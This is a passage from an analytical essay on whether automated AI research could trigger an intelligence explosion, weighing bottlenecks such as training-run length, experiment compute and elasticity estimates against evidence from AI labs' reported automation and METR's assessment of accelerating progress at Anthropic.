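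If the lower figure holds for large changes, halving the time doubles the cost. Spending twice as much in half the time means employing four times as many people at once. With the higher figure, halving the time requires eight times as many. These ratios correspond to a λ of between a third and a half in the research equation, so a hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up a project only five to ten times. But those firms were making moderate changes to ordinary projects, so this calculation extrapolates far beyond their experience.

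The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, is the standard example of spending money to save time on a much larger scale. In 1942 nobody knew which method of producing the explosive material would work, so the project developed three ways of enriching uranium and built reactors to make plutonium, all at the same time. It tested a bomb in July 1945, after about three years and $2 billion (tens of billions in today's money). About 90% of that money paid for factories and for producing the material. The physicists finished designing the uranium bomb months before the factories had made enough uranium for one, so faster thinking about the design would not have made that bomb ready sooner.

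The Covid-19 vaccines came even faster by the standards of their field. They took seven months on average from the start of trials to emergency authorisation, while the median vaccine of the previous five years had taken nine years and four months. Companies overlapped the trial phases, and built factories and made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The American government committed well over $10 billion to this, accepting that it might have to throw some doses away.

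Some steps in developing the Covid-19 vaccines took almost as long as usual. For the two leading vaccines, participants had to wait three or four weeks between doses, and the regulator wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose. The trials also couldn't finish until enough participants had caught the virus. That happened within months in a pandemic, but it could have taken years with a rarer disease. Scientists had also done much of the slow work in earlier decades of research on messenger RNA and other coronaviruses.

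### Training runs as slow experiments

AI research also has to wait for training runs, which Chan and colleagues report can take three months or more for a leading model. They also calculate that full automation could make AI progress ten times faster within about a year and a half, if returns to research stayed at recent estimates and no other bottleneck appeared. At that speed, a three-month training run would span as much progress as two and a half years at today's pace, and the new model could be out of date before it was finished.

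Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If algorithms become 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut training time to a third and use the remaining tenfold gain to train a better model. As long as each run is somewhat shorter than the last, progress can continue to accelerate.

Companies choose the length of their training runs, and faster progress would give them a reason to choose shorter ones. A company that wants the best possible model by a certain date can start early and train for longer, or start late and use better chips and algorithms. If technology improves at a continuous rate g, the result of a run of length L is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is highest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same price. That makes g about 1.4 a year and the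 best length 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times faster, the best length would be about one month. Runs have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI expects them to reach the longest worthwhile length around 2027.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates that retraining would make the acceleration take about 20% longer but would not prevent it. Its central assumption is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double five times before the pace of progress doubles. With retraining, it has to double six times, because one doubling is used to halve the length of training runs.

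The delay is much larger if automation arrives suddenly. In a simple simulation where software progress is already about ten times faster than today but training runs still last 100 days, retraining lengthens the explosion from 5 months to 16. If runs start at 30 days, the explosion takes 10 months. Both results assume that a company can shorten a run by using more chips or more efficient methods. If sequential steps set a minimum length for each run, retraining could slow progress much more.

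Researchers could also avoid some full training runs by improving an existing model through further training, better tools or better instructions. Chan and colleagues say that there is no direct evidence on how much training time would hold back progress, and that nobody knows how much these workarounds can help. For now, training time seems more likely to slow progress than to stop it, since it is partly a choice and there are obvious ways to shorten it.

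### Can better thinking make trials shorter?

A similar reply applies to drugs. Even if nobody can speed up a patient's recovery, better thinking might reduce the number of patients, trials or failures needed to get a drug approved.

Amodei's main argument is that drugs that work much better than today's could be tested in smaller, quicker trials. Many trials are large because the drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by only a few months, he notes, and researchers need many patients to distinguish such a small effect from chance. The number needed is roughly proportional to one over the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many patients. At the same recruitment rate, 16 months of enrolment would become four. But if the benefit takes a year to appear, researchers must still follow each patient for that year. Drugs against ageing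 would be the extreme case, and Amodei thinks testing them quickly would require an early measurement that reliably predicts the later result.

Only 6.7% of drugs that enter Phase I eventually win approval, according to Citeline's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (2024), so companies start about 15 programmes for each success. Doubling the success rate would yield twice as many drugs from the same number of programmes, but each would take as long as before. Avoiding a failure can save years, though, when that failure would have sent researchers back to the start.

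Regulators could also accept less evidence. American drugs with accelerated approval, which often relies on an early sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, finish clinical development about three years sooner than others. *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs* reports that, among drugs for rare diseases, the cancer drug adagrasib finished in only 2.9 years. These comparisons probably overstate the time saved by the faster routes, because regulators reserve them for drugs that already look promising. The drawback of accepting less evidence is that an early sign of benefit can turn out to be wrong.

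Faster regulatory review would save less time. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the regulator's median review time fell from 26.6 months before 1992 to 9.9 months in the most recent period, so removing the review entirely would save less than a year. For comparison, innovative drugs approved in China in 2023, under a different regulator, took an average of 7.2 years from permission for the first trial to permission to sell, according to *Current landscape of innovative drug development and regulatory support in China*.

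AI-designed drugs are an early test of these hopes. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and had a candidate in about 18 months. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, lung capacity rose by 98 millilitres over 12 weeks in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on a placebo. The result is encouraging, but the trial was too small and short to establish that the drug works. An eczema treatment from another AI company, BenevolentAI, failed in Phase II in 2023.

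Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further. Its makers found the molecule using physics simulation and machine learning, and the drug company Takeda reported in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Whether it counts as AI-designed depends on how much of the discovery is credited to the simulation rather than the machine learning.

Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, compares AI-assisted programmes with others at small drug companies. Over the latest three years, 75% of the AI-assisted programmes succeeded in Phase I, a substantially higher rate than for the others. In Phase II the two groups did about equally well, and too few AI-assisted programmes have reached Phase III for a comparison. The sample is small, and companies that use AI may differ in other ways.

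The difference between the phases would make sense if AI is currently better at designing safe molecules than at understanding disease. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule, typically against a target that biologists already knew, and drugs aimed at a poorly chosen target tend to fail in Phase II. Still, more candidates are surviving Phase I without failing more often in Phase II, so the same number of programmes should yield more drugs, though Roland finds no sign yet that they arrive any sooner.

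## Would a shortage of computing power for experiments hold back automated AI research?

Theory rarely shows whether a change to an AI model will improve it, so researchers train one model with the change and one without, and compare them. Every comparison uses computing power, so researchers have to wait for chips. A laboratory with a million automated researchers and no new chips could have far more ideas than it could test.

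AI companies already spend most of their research compute on finding out what works. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and about 10% of that paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for trial runs of various sizes, synthetic training data, basic research and unreleased models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, did the same calculation for two much smaller Chinese companies and found that final runs took 23% of the total at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai.

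The OpenAI figures come from leaked investor documents that included projections for the last quarter. The figures measure spending, and experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of computation than of spending. The split may have changed since, as OpenAI's compute budget has grown to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

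In 2024 OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on experiments and related work, $0.5 billion on final training runs and $1.8 billion on running models for users. If that split is roughly right, a laboratory can't run many more experiments by reassigning its chips. Moving all the other spending to experiments would have increased them by only half, and would have left no chips to run automated researchers.

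### How a fixed stock of chips could cap research

The research equation treats research input (R) as a single quantity. To see what happens when researchers multiply and chips do not, economists split it in two with a *production function*, a formula that turns inputs into an output:

R = [aE^ρ + (1−a)N^ρ]^(1/ρ)

- E is experiment compute.
- N is research labour, from people and automated researchers together.
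- a is the weight of experiment compute, between 0 and 1.
- ρ is (σ−1)/σ, which restates the elasticity of substitution in a form that suits the formula. It is negative when σ is below 1.

If a is 0.5 and E and N both start at 1, R also starts at 1. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes R = 1/(0.5 + 0.5/N). As N grows, 0.5/N shrinks towards zero and R approaches 1/0.5, or 2, the same limit as in the bakery with unlimited bakers. R has a ceiling whenever σ is below 1, because ρ is then negative and N^ρ shrinks towards zero as N grows. The ceiling is 0.5^(1/ρ), shown in the last column of this table.

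| σ | R with 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Increasing σ from 0.7 to 0.9 raises the ceiling a hundredfold, so a fairly small error in σ can completely change the conclusion. But with ten times the labour, the two values give nearly the same result, so a laboratory could automate much of its research before anyone could tell from its progress which row of the table applied.

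The ceiling also depends on a, the weight on experiment compute. If σ is 0.7, a weight of two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 5 to 2.6, and a weight of one-third raises it to 13.

A ceiling on R would limit the speed of the acceleration and eventually end it, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research input stayed constant. In the research equation, the pace of progress returns to its starting level once the technology level has risen by a factor of the ceiling raised to the power r (the returns to research). With a ceiling of 5, that happens after at most a fivefold improvement if r is 1, or a 25-fold improvement if r is 2.

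Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that when σ is below 1 and E is fixed, growth can run away only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. They think that condition is implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then produce runaway growth without any automation.

A fixed supply of chips holds back research even when σ is exactly 1 and there is no ceiling, because an extra 1% of labour then adds only (1−a)% to research input. This means r has to exceed 1/(1−a) instead of 1. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate a from compute's share of research spending, which they put at about two-thirds. That raises the threshold for r to 3, and all their estimates of r are below that. Eth and Davidson made the same kind of correction when they halved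 their range for r, but a threshold of 3 would require dividing it by three.

### Opposite answers from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had only 27 yearly observations because some of these companies are young. They looked at how much more compute per researcher the companies bought as compute got cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A larger increase implies a higher σ.

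The estimate of σ depends on what counts as the second input. With all research compute as the input, the estimate is 2.58, which would mean that limited compute puts no ceiling on research progress. With the number of experiments each laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models, the estimate is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers achieves nothing without more experiments.

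An invented example shows how the same spending can support both conclusions. A laboratory spends $50 million on researchers and $50 million on compute. The price of compute then halves, wages and staff stay the same, and the laboratory raises its compute spending to $100 million. It now has four times as much compute per researcher. This ratio has doubled twice in response to a single halving of the relative price of compute, so σ appears to be 2.

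Suppose the largest models have meanwhile grown to need four times as much compute. An experiment at that size now costs twice as much, and the laboratory can afford the same number as before. The relative price has doubled but the ratio of experiments to researchers hasn't changed, so σ appears to be 0.

The real data have the same pattern. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but models grew so quickly that experiments near the frontier became more expensive.

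Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio that comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments, and they warn that it could make the −0.10 badly wrong. The 2.58 falls to 0.89, low enough to bring the ceiling back, when they calculate the price of compute another way. With data from 2020 onwards only, it is 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67.

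They give one reason to doubt the 2.58 estimate. If raw compute were the right input, adjusting for the size of the largest models should not have changed the estimate, but it changed it enormously. This supports using frontier experiments as the input instead, though only weakly, because there is so little data.

Better measurements of σ would still not show whether today's discoveries will make the same chips more useful later. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the production function describes a single period, so it gives only the output from today's chips and researchers.

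Suppose that an algorithm halves the compute needed both to run an automated researcher and to train a test model of a given ability. The laboratory can then run twice as many researchers and twice as many experiments. Because both inputs double, R doubles whatever the value of σ, and the ceiling rises as the technology improves. The condition for acceleration is again that r exceeds 1.

But if the experiments have to be close in size to the largest models, the benefit disappears, because the laboratory also uses the better algorithm in its largest models and can run no more experiments at that size than before. The value of σ therefore matters less than whether researchers can keep learning what they need from experiments much smaller than the final model.

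### Can better thinking make up for missing chips?

Tom Davidson, Eth's co-author, thinks there is a good chance that compute would not hold back automated research until late in the process. He sets out his reasons in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He was replying to researchers at Epoch AI, who had taken a σ of 0.7 from a study of American manufacturing and argued that any software-only acceleration would fizzle out before software had become ten times more efficient. (With a ceiling of 5 and an r of about 1, the formula gives the same answer.)

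Davidson doubts that an estimate from factories applies to AI research. The ratio of workers to machines in such studies typically varies by only about a factor of two, but automation could change it by many orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast automated researchers could reorganise in days or weeks.

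These are good reasons not to rely on 0.7, but they don't show that the right number is higher. A new way of doing research would itself need testing on scarce chips.

His more important reply is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments, which use a shrinking fraction of the laboratory's chips. He adds that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it didn't.

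Josephson (2025) answers in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that "small" experiments have grown too. A test on a few hundred modern chips is small next to a final training run, but it uses far more compute than researchers had a few years earlier. Tests of this size may be large enough to show which ideas will work at full scale. Multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique, showed little benefit in the small models of 2019 and became important only when models got much bigger.

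Steady progress in the past shows that researchers can manage with fewer full-size experiments while mid-sized ones keep growing, but not that they could manage if all experiments stopped growing. Whitfill and Wu add that if researchers can learn as much from a test a thousandth the size of a frontier model, they can run a thousand times as many tests, but this is a one-off gain. To keep relaxing the limit, researchers would have to get steadily better at extrapolating from small tests.

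Davidson also expects automated researchers to choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) now provides direct evidence on this. In the study, 20 AI models and 24 human experts decided which experiments to run on eight AI research problems, and the same AI coding agent carried them out on a single chip, with a limit of 40 hours of chip time. To match the best human's score on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 needed 2.3 times less compute on average (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

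In the production function, this has the same effect as having 2.3 times as many chips, so it would raise a ceiling of 5 to about 12. Continued improvement would raise it further. Among leading models, this multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The ratio of the models' final scores to the experts' has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no recent acceleration.

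The test favours the models in some ways. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately chose problems with quick feedback. They also did not count the compute used for the models' own reasoning, which in a real laboratory would compete with the experiments for chips. But the runs with Opus 5.5 cost about a thirtieth as much as those with human experts, so a bigger budget might have improved its results.

AI agents did worse in a test that was closer to real model training. In *MLS-Bench* (2026), agents working on five problems in language-model pretraining normally got three full-size runs. When they could instead divide the compute for two of those runs among experiments of any size, their results generally got worse, which suggests that they divided it poorly. *MLS-Bench* appeared in May, months before Opus 5.5, so newer models may be better at dividing compute.

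Davidson's own guess is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. He finds it implausible that an unlimited number of brilliant researchers could make software progress only ten times faster, and somewhat implausible that the limit is 30 times. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited help. He accepts that a sceptic could simply insist that the maximum speed-up is low.

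He gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute rises at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Effective compute is the physical amount multiplied by the gains from better software. At the bottom of his range for σ, the ceiling is 32, and unless experiments came to need less compute, r would have to be above 3 for software to improve 100,000-fold before its pace fell back to where it began. The scenario therefore requires a σ very close to 1, unusually high returns to research, or experiments that need less and less compute without becoming less informative. This makes the upper half of his 10–40% range look generous.

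### Did past software gains depend on growing scale?

If small experiments are a good guide, the improvements that mattered most should also have worked in small models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, using the algorithms behind Epoch's estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in language model efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

Researchers first removed improvements from a small modern model one at a time. Most of the improvements each saved less than half of the training compute. Together, they made training only 7.9 times more efficient, including the gain from switching from an older design, the LSTM, to the Transformer, which nearly all language models now use. When the researchers added published estimates for improvements they had not tested, the total gain was still less than 100 times.

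They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Extending the trend to the much larger training runs of 2023 gives an advantage of at least 352 times.

The other big gain came from a better rule for dividing a training budget between a larger model and more data. An influential rule from 2020 recommended too little data, partly because it was based on small models. By 2023 the corrected rule was reducing the computing power needed by a factor of 3.7. Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360 times. Measured in doublings, 88% of that gain comes from the Transformer and the corrected rule.

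A large part of measured software progress may have required no new ideas after the Transformer, because its lead over the LSTM widened each time researchers trained a bigger model. Gundlach and colleagues show that a series of ever-larger models can appear to show software progress of 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but none when compared with ordinary Transformers. They conclude that limits on compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress and make important algorithms harder to recognise, since some might look useless in small tests.

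Josephson's team reached a similar view after reviewing the literature and running tests on a small version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of 3.5 times, whereas the Transformer gives 10 to 50 times at large scale. The tests themselves provide little support for this view because they included only one advance that depends on scale, as a commenter on the article's LessWrong page pointed out.

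The evidence from Gundlach and colleagues also has a large gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that they extrapolated trends from tiny models across about five orders of magnitude and ran no experiments on training data, even though better data may account for much of the progress. The article also notes that AI models improved during a recent year when training compute grew little, which is hard to explain if the gains come from scale.

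One possible reply to Gundlach and colleagues is that researchers looked for algorithms that work at large scale because compute was growing. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for other kinds of improvement and might find them. But many academic researchers have always had small budgets and strong reason to look for algorithms that help small models, and the improvements of this kind that Gundlach and colleagues tested added up to very little. Either such gains are scarce or people are bad at finding them, and automated researchers would help only in the second case.

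A fixed stock of chips would also be large. Switching to the Transformer would have given a laboratory with a fixed stock of 2023's chips a gain of a factor of hundreds. Automated researchers could still discover the next such design and get its full benefit at that scale. They would lose the further gains that come from adding chips, which suggests that software progress would slow rather than stop.

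### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that further theory and analysis of messy historical data will add little, and that the field should run experiments instead. They propose randomly assigning researchers to different compute budgets and comparing how much software progress each group makes. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and vary algorithms and training data separately to see which matters more. They admit that only a few companies have enough chips to run such tests at frontier scale.

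Later studies cover parts of this programme. Gundlach and colleagues ran the scaling test, but on very small models. *MLS-Bench* varied how agents could use a fixed amount of compute.

It would be hard to test randomly assigned compute budgets on human researchers. METR reports that it is already very difficult to measure accurately how much AI help raises researchers' productivity, and such an experiment would probably run into similar trouble. It would be easier to run on AI agents. In *RSIGym* (2026), an agent gets a fixed budget for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and has to stop when the money runs out. Experimenters can keep the problem the same and change only the budget.

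Estimating σ would also require varying the amount of research labour, for instance by giving more agents the same total budget for experiments. The variation would have to be large. With ten times the labour, research input is multiplied by 2.4 if σ is 0.7 and by 2.9 if σ is 0.9, and ordinary noise could easily hide that difference. With a thousand times the labour, the figures are 4.5 and 17, which even a rough experiment could probably tell apart.

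## Has AI progress sped up as AI has taken over research work?

AI companies already use AI systems to do part of their research, so their recent progress is a rough test of how much the limits matter. By the companies' own figures, AI's share of the work is large and growing quickly. The pace of progress has changed much less, and any change is hard to see in released models.

### What the laboratories count

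According to Anthropic figures reported in Fortune (2026), Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into the company's codebase, and engineers there ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Both figures measure code, which is easy to count, but writing code is only part of research.

Anthropic published a broader measure in September 2026. It sorted its model development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had taken over each one. By this measure, Claude led, under human supervision, less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. It also published only totals, as Tadepalli notes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads.

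OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company has, by its own measurements, reached its earlier goal of an "automated research intern". Such a system can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. People still had to step in on more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range.

Employees give much higher figures for their own productivity. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold gain in spring 2026. By October, in informal polls, they estimated a roughly 12-fold gain from the company's best unreleased model, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A METR survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

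There are good reasons to distrust such survey answers. METR (2026) criticised the sample size, wording and level of detail of an earlier Anthropic survey, and its own research had shown that people struggle to answer such questions accurately. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also treated the October polls as very weak evidence, partly because staff had answered them with little effort.

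### From a large share of the work to a small change in pace

If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the staff moved to the other 74%, they would finish everything only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). AI also helps with tasks that it doesn't lead, and that may matter more. Anthropic's staff told METR that research advances mainly through AI assistance, and that AI makes few contributions entirely on its own.

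The slow steps also limit overall progress more as the others speed up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that code review became the constraint at Anthropic because Claude could write code faster than people could check it. The company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, thinks that eight times as much code still implies a large gain in productivity. Assuming that each line is as good as before, he finds that coding agents have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done under every standard economic model he tried (Kwa 2026). If coding had been half the job and was needed in fixed proportion to the other half, researchers could have used at most twice as much code, even if writing it took no time. An eightfold rise therefore suggests that extra code can replace some of the other work, for example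 when researchers test an idea instead of debating it.

Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One reader replied that people can now test more product ideas, but find good ones about as often as before. If so, much of the extra code has little value, and the line count overstates the gain.

When researchers become more productive, AI progress speeds up by a smaller factor. Suppose AI makes every researcher four times as productive. If labour has a weight of one-third in research and experiment compute has the other two-thirds, research input rises only 1.6-fold (the cube root of 4). Suppose also that the pace of software improvement is proportional to research input, and that better software and more compute have each supplied half of recent AI progress. Software would then improve 1.6 times as fast, but AI progress overall would be only 1.3 times as fast.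 Even a twelvefold gain in productivity would make overall progress only 1.6 times as fast.

### How fast are the models improving?

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* calls an upward curve in benchmark results the clearest possible sign of an acceleration. Scores on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines 37 benchmarks, have risen faster since early 2024, but that speed-up began about a year before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. The top score among released models rose about 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, barely above the average of 14 to 15 since 2024.

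METR's *time horizon* is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025 as a whole, but every 131 days from 2023. METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached that level in spring 2026, so the measure can't reliably show whether progress has sped up since.

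The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but said a speedup of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

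Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analysis methods give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's figure may be higher because its earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

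METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, though other factors probably contributed to its start in late 2025.

The result depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger thezvi accepts in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 in its report on Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

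Anthropic had been more cautious in a report it published in August, where it wrote that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 in the private version and called a higher figure plausible.

Few people can check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it is.

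METR saw no sign of a shortage of algorithms, compute or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. However, its view of such bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

The pace of progress at Anthropic has probably risen, though far less than one might expect from the automation figures. A faster year doesn't show that the pace will keep rising. The company was also adding chips and staff, and a one-off speed-up would at first look the same as a continuing acceleration.

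### Is the feedback strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues try to answer this by multiplying three numbers. If the product is above 1, AI progress can keep accelerating without more chips or people.

- The first is the returns to research, r, which they put at 1.
- The second is the percentage by which research input rises when AI gains one point on the Epoch index. They have almost no direct evidence for this, so they leave it unknown.
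- The third is the effect of algorithmic efficiency on the index, which they put at 6.5. Each doubling of training compute has come with about 4.5 more points, and they assume that a doubling of efficiency is worth the same.

The condition is 1 × (the unknown number) × 6.5 > 1, so the unknown number has to be above 0.15. When r is 1, research input must grow as fast as efficiency to keep the pace constant. Each extra point on the index requires about 15% more efficiency, so it has to raise research productivity by more than about 15% to meet the condition. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching from one to the other would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity by that much.

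Their estimate of the actual figure starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released with Claude Code in February 2025. There was then no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive, and one randomised trial found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the time it came out Anthropic's staff had reported their fourfold gain. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point (the natural logarithm of 4, divided by 16). Reaching the threshold would have taken about a 12-fold gain.

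Even an average of 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and his co-authors think the staff overestimated their gain. That gain also applies only to people's work, not to research as a whole. If labour has a weight of one-third, the fourfold gain comes to only about 3% per point.

But an average can hide a rise in the value of each point, and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, each of those would be worth about 17%, which is above the threshold. Tests of research decisions at Anthropic also suggest a rise. Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than the human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

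The October polls suggest the same, though they may be weak evidence. Staff reported a 12-fold gain, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. That doubling meets the 15% threshold if the newer model is no more than about 4.5 points ahead of Mythos 5.

Spending offers another way to estimate the unknown number. Cunningham and his co-authors calculate from older studies that one more index point is worth as much as running 15% to 30% more copies of an AI system. If running AI systems took up half of a laboratory's research budget, 30% more copies would add about 15% to research input, which is just enough. If a point is worth only 15% more copies, running AI systems would have to take up the entire budget to add the same 15%.

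No company publishes the share of its research work that AI does, but it is clearly rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. But that share of compute must have started at 1% at most, since it can't exceed 100% now.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. The next table gives the threshold for other estimates of algorithmic progress, again assuming that research input triples each year.

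| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would already be enough. If many algorithms help only when training runs get bigger, as Gundlach and colleagues found, the third number would be lower on a fixed stock of chips and the threshold would be higher. In their research note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. It is more useful for showing what to measure than as evidence that the feedback is too weak.

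### More kinds of task, and less compute for each

A single figure for AI's help also combines improvements in the range of research tasks AI can do with reductions in the computing power it needs for the same tasks. Tadepalli thinks these two kinds of improvement have to happen together. The standard research equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could replace one of the best researchers in the field. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and for the same reason he doubts that many copies of a weak model can replace a better one.

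His model treats research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.61. If AI can do half of the tasks, an unlimited supply of AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, output can rise at most about 370-fold.

A laboratory gets near that ceiling only if it has enough AI labour. When AI learns new kinds of task and the number of chips stays fixed, the same automated researchers have to cover more work. Their number can grow only if each needs less computing power, which Tadepalli compares to population growth. Neither broader abilities nor lower computing needs can therefore make up for a lack of the other.

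He gives each improvement its own version of r, and both have to be above 1. For efficiency, he estimates that AI's output per unit of compute on a given task grows about 2.5-fold a year. The number of research staff at the leading companies grows about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio of the two growth rates is 1.07, just above the threshold.

There is no complete public list of the research tasks AI can do, so he uses METR's time horizons. He attributes 46% of their growth to better software and the rest to more compute. He estimates from the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This gives 3.45 relative to the growth in research staff, after allowing for how strongly the tasks depend on one another.

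Because all of these inputs are uncertain, he drew each one at random from its plausible range and repeated this 200,000 times.

| Improvement | Baseline estimate | 95% interval | Share of draws above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less compute per task | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| More kinds of task | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | | | 49% |

The 49% is a share of draws from ranges that Tadepalli chose to cover the published estimates, and he says it is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws.

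His model leaves out experiment compute, which he acknowledges could be one of the biggest bottlenecks. In the earlier case where compute has a weight of two-thirds and σ is 1, r has to exceed 3 instead of 1. His efficiency estimate would fall short of that even at the top of its interval, unless better algorithms also reduced the compute that experiments need. The 49% is therefore how often AI labour could sustain an acceleration if experiments were never the constraint.

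The model may also underestimate how much AI could speed up progress, because it can't represent an acceleration that comes from superhuman judgement. If AI became better than any person at choosing research directions, the model would count this only as a gain in efficiency.

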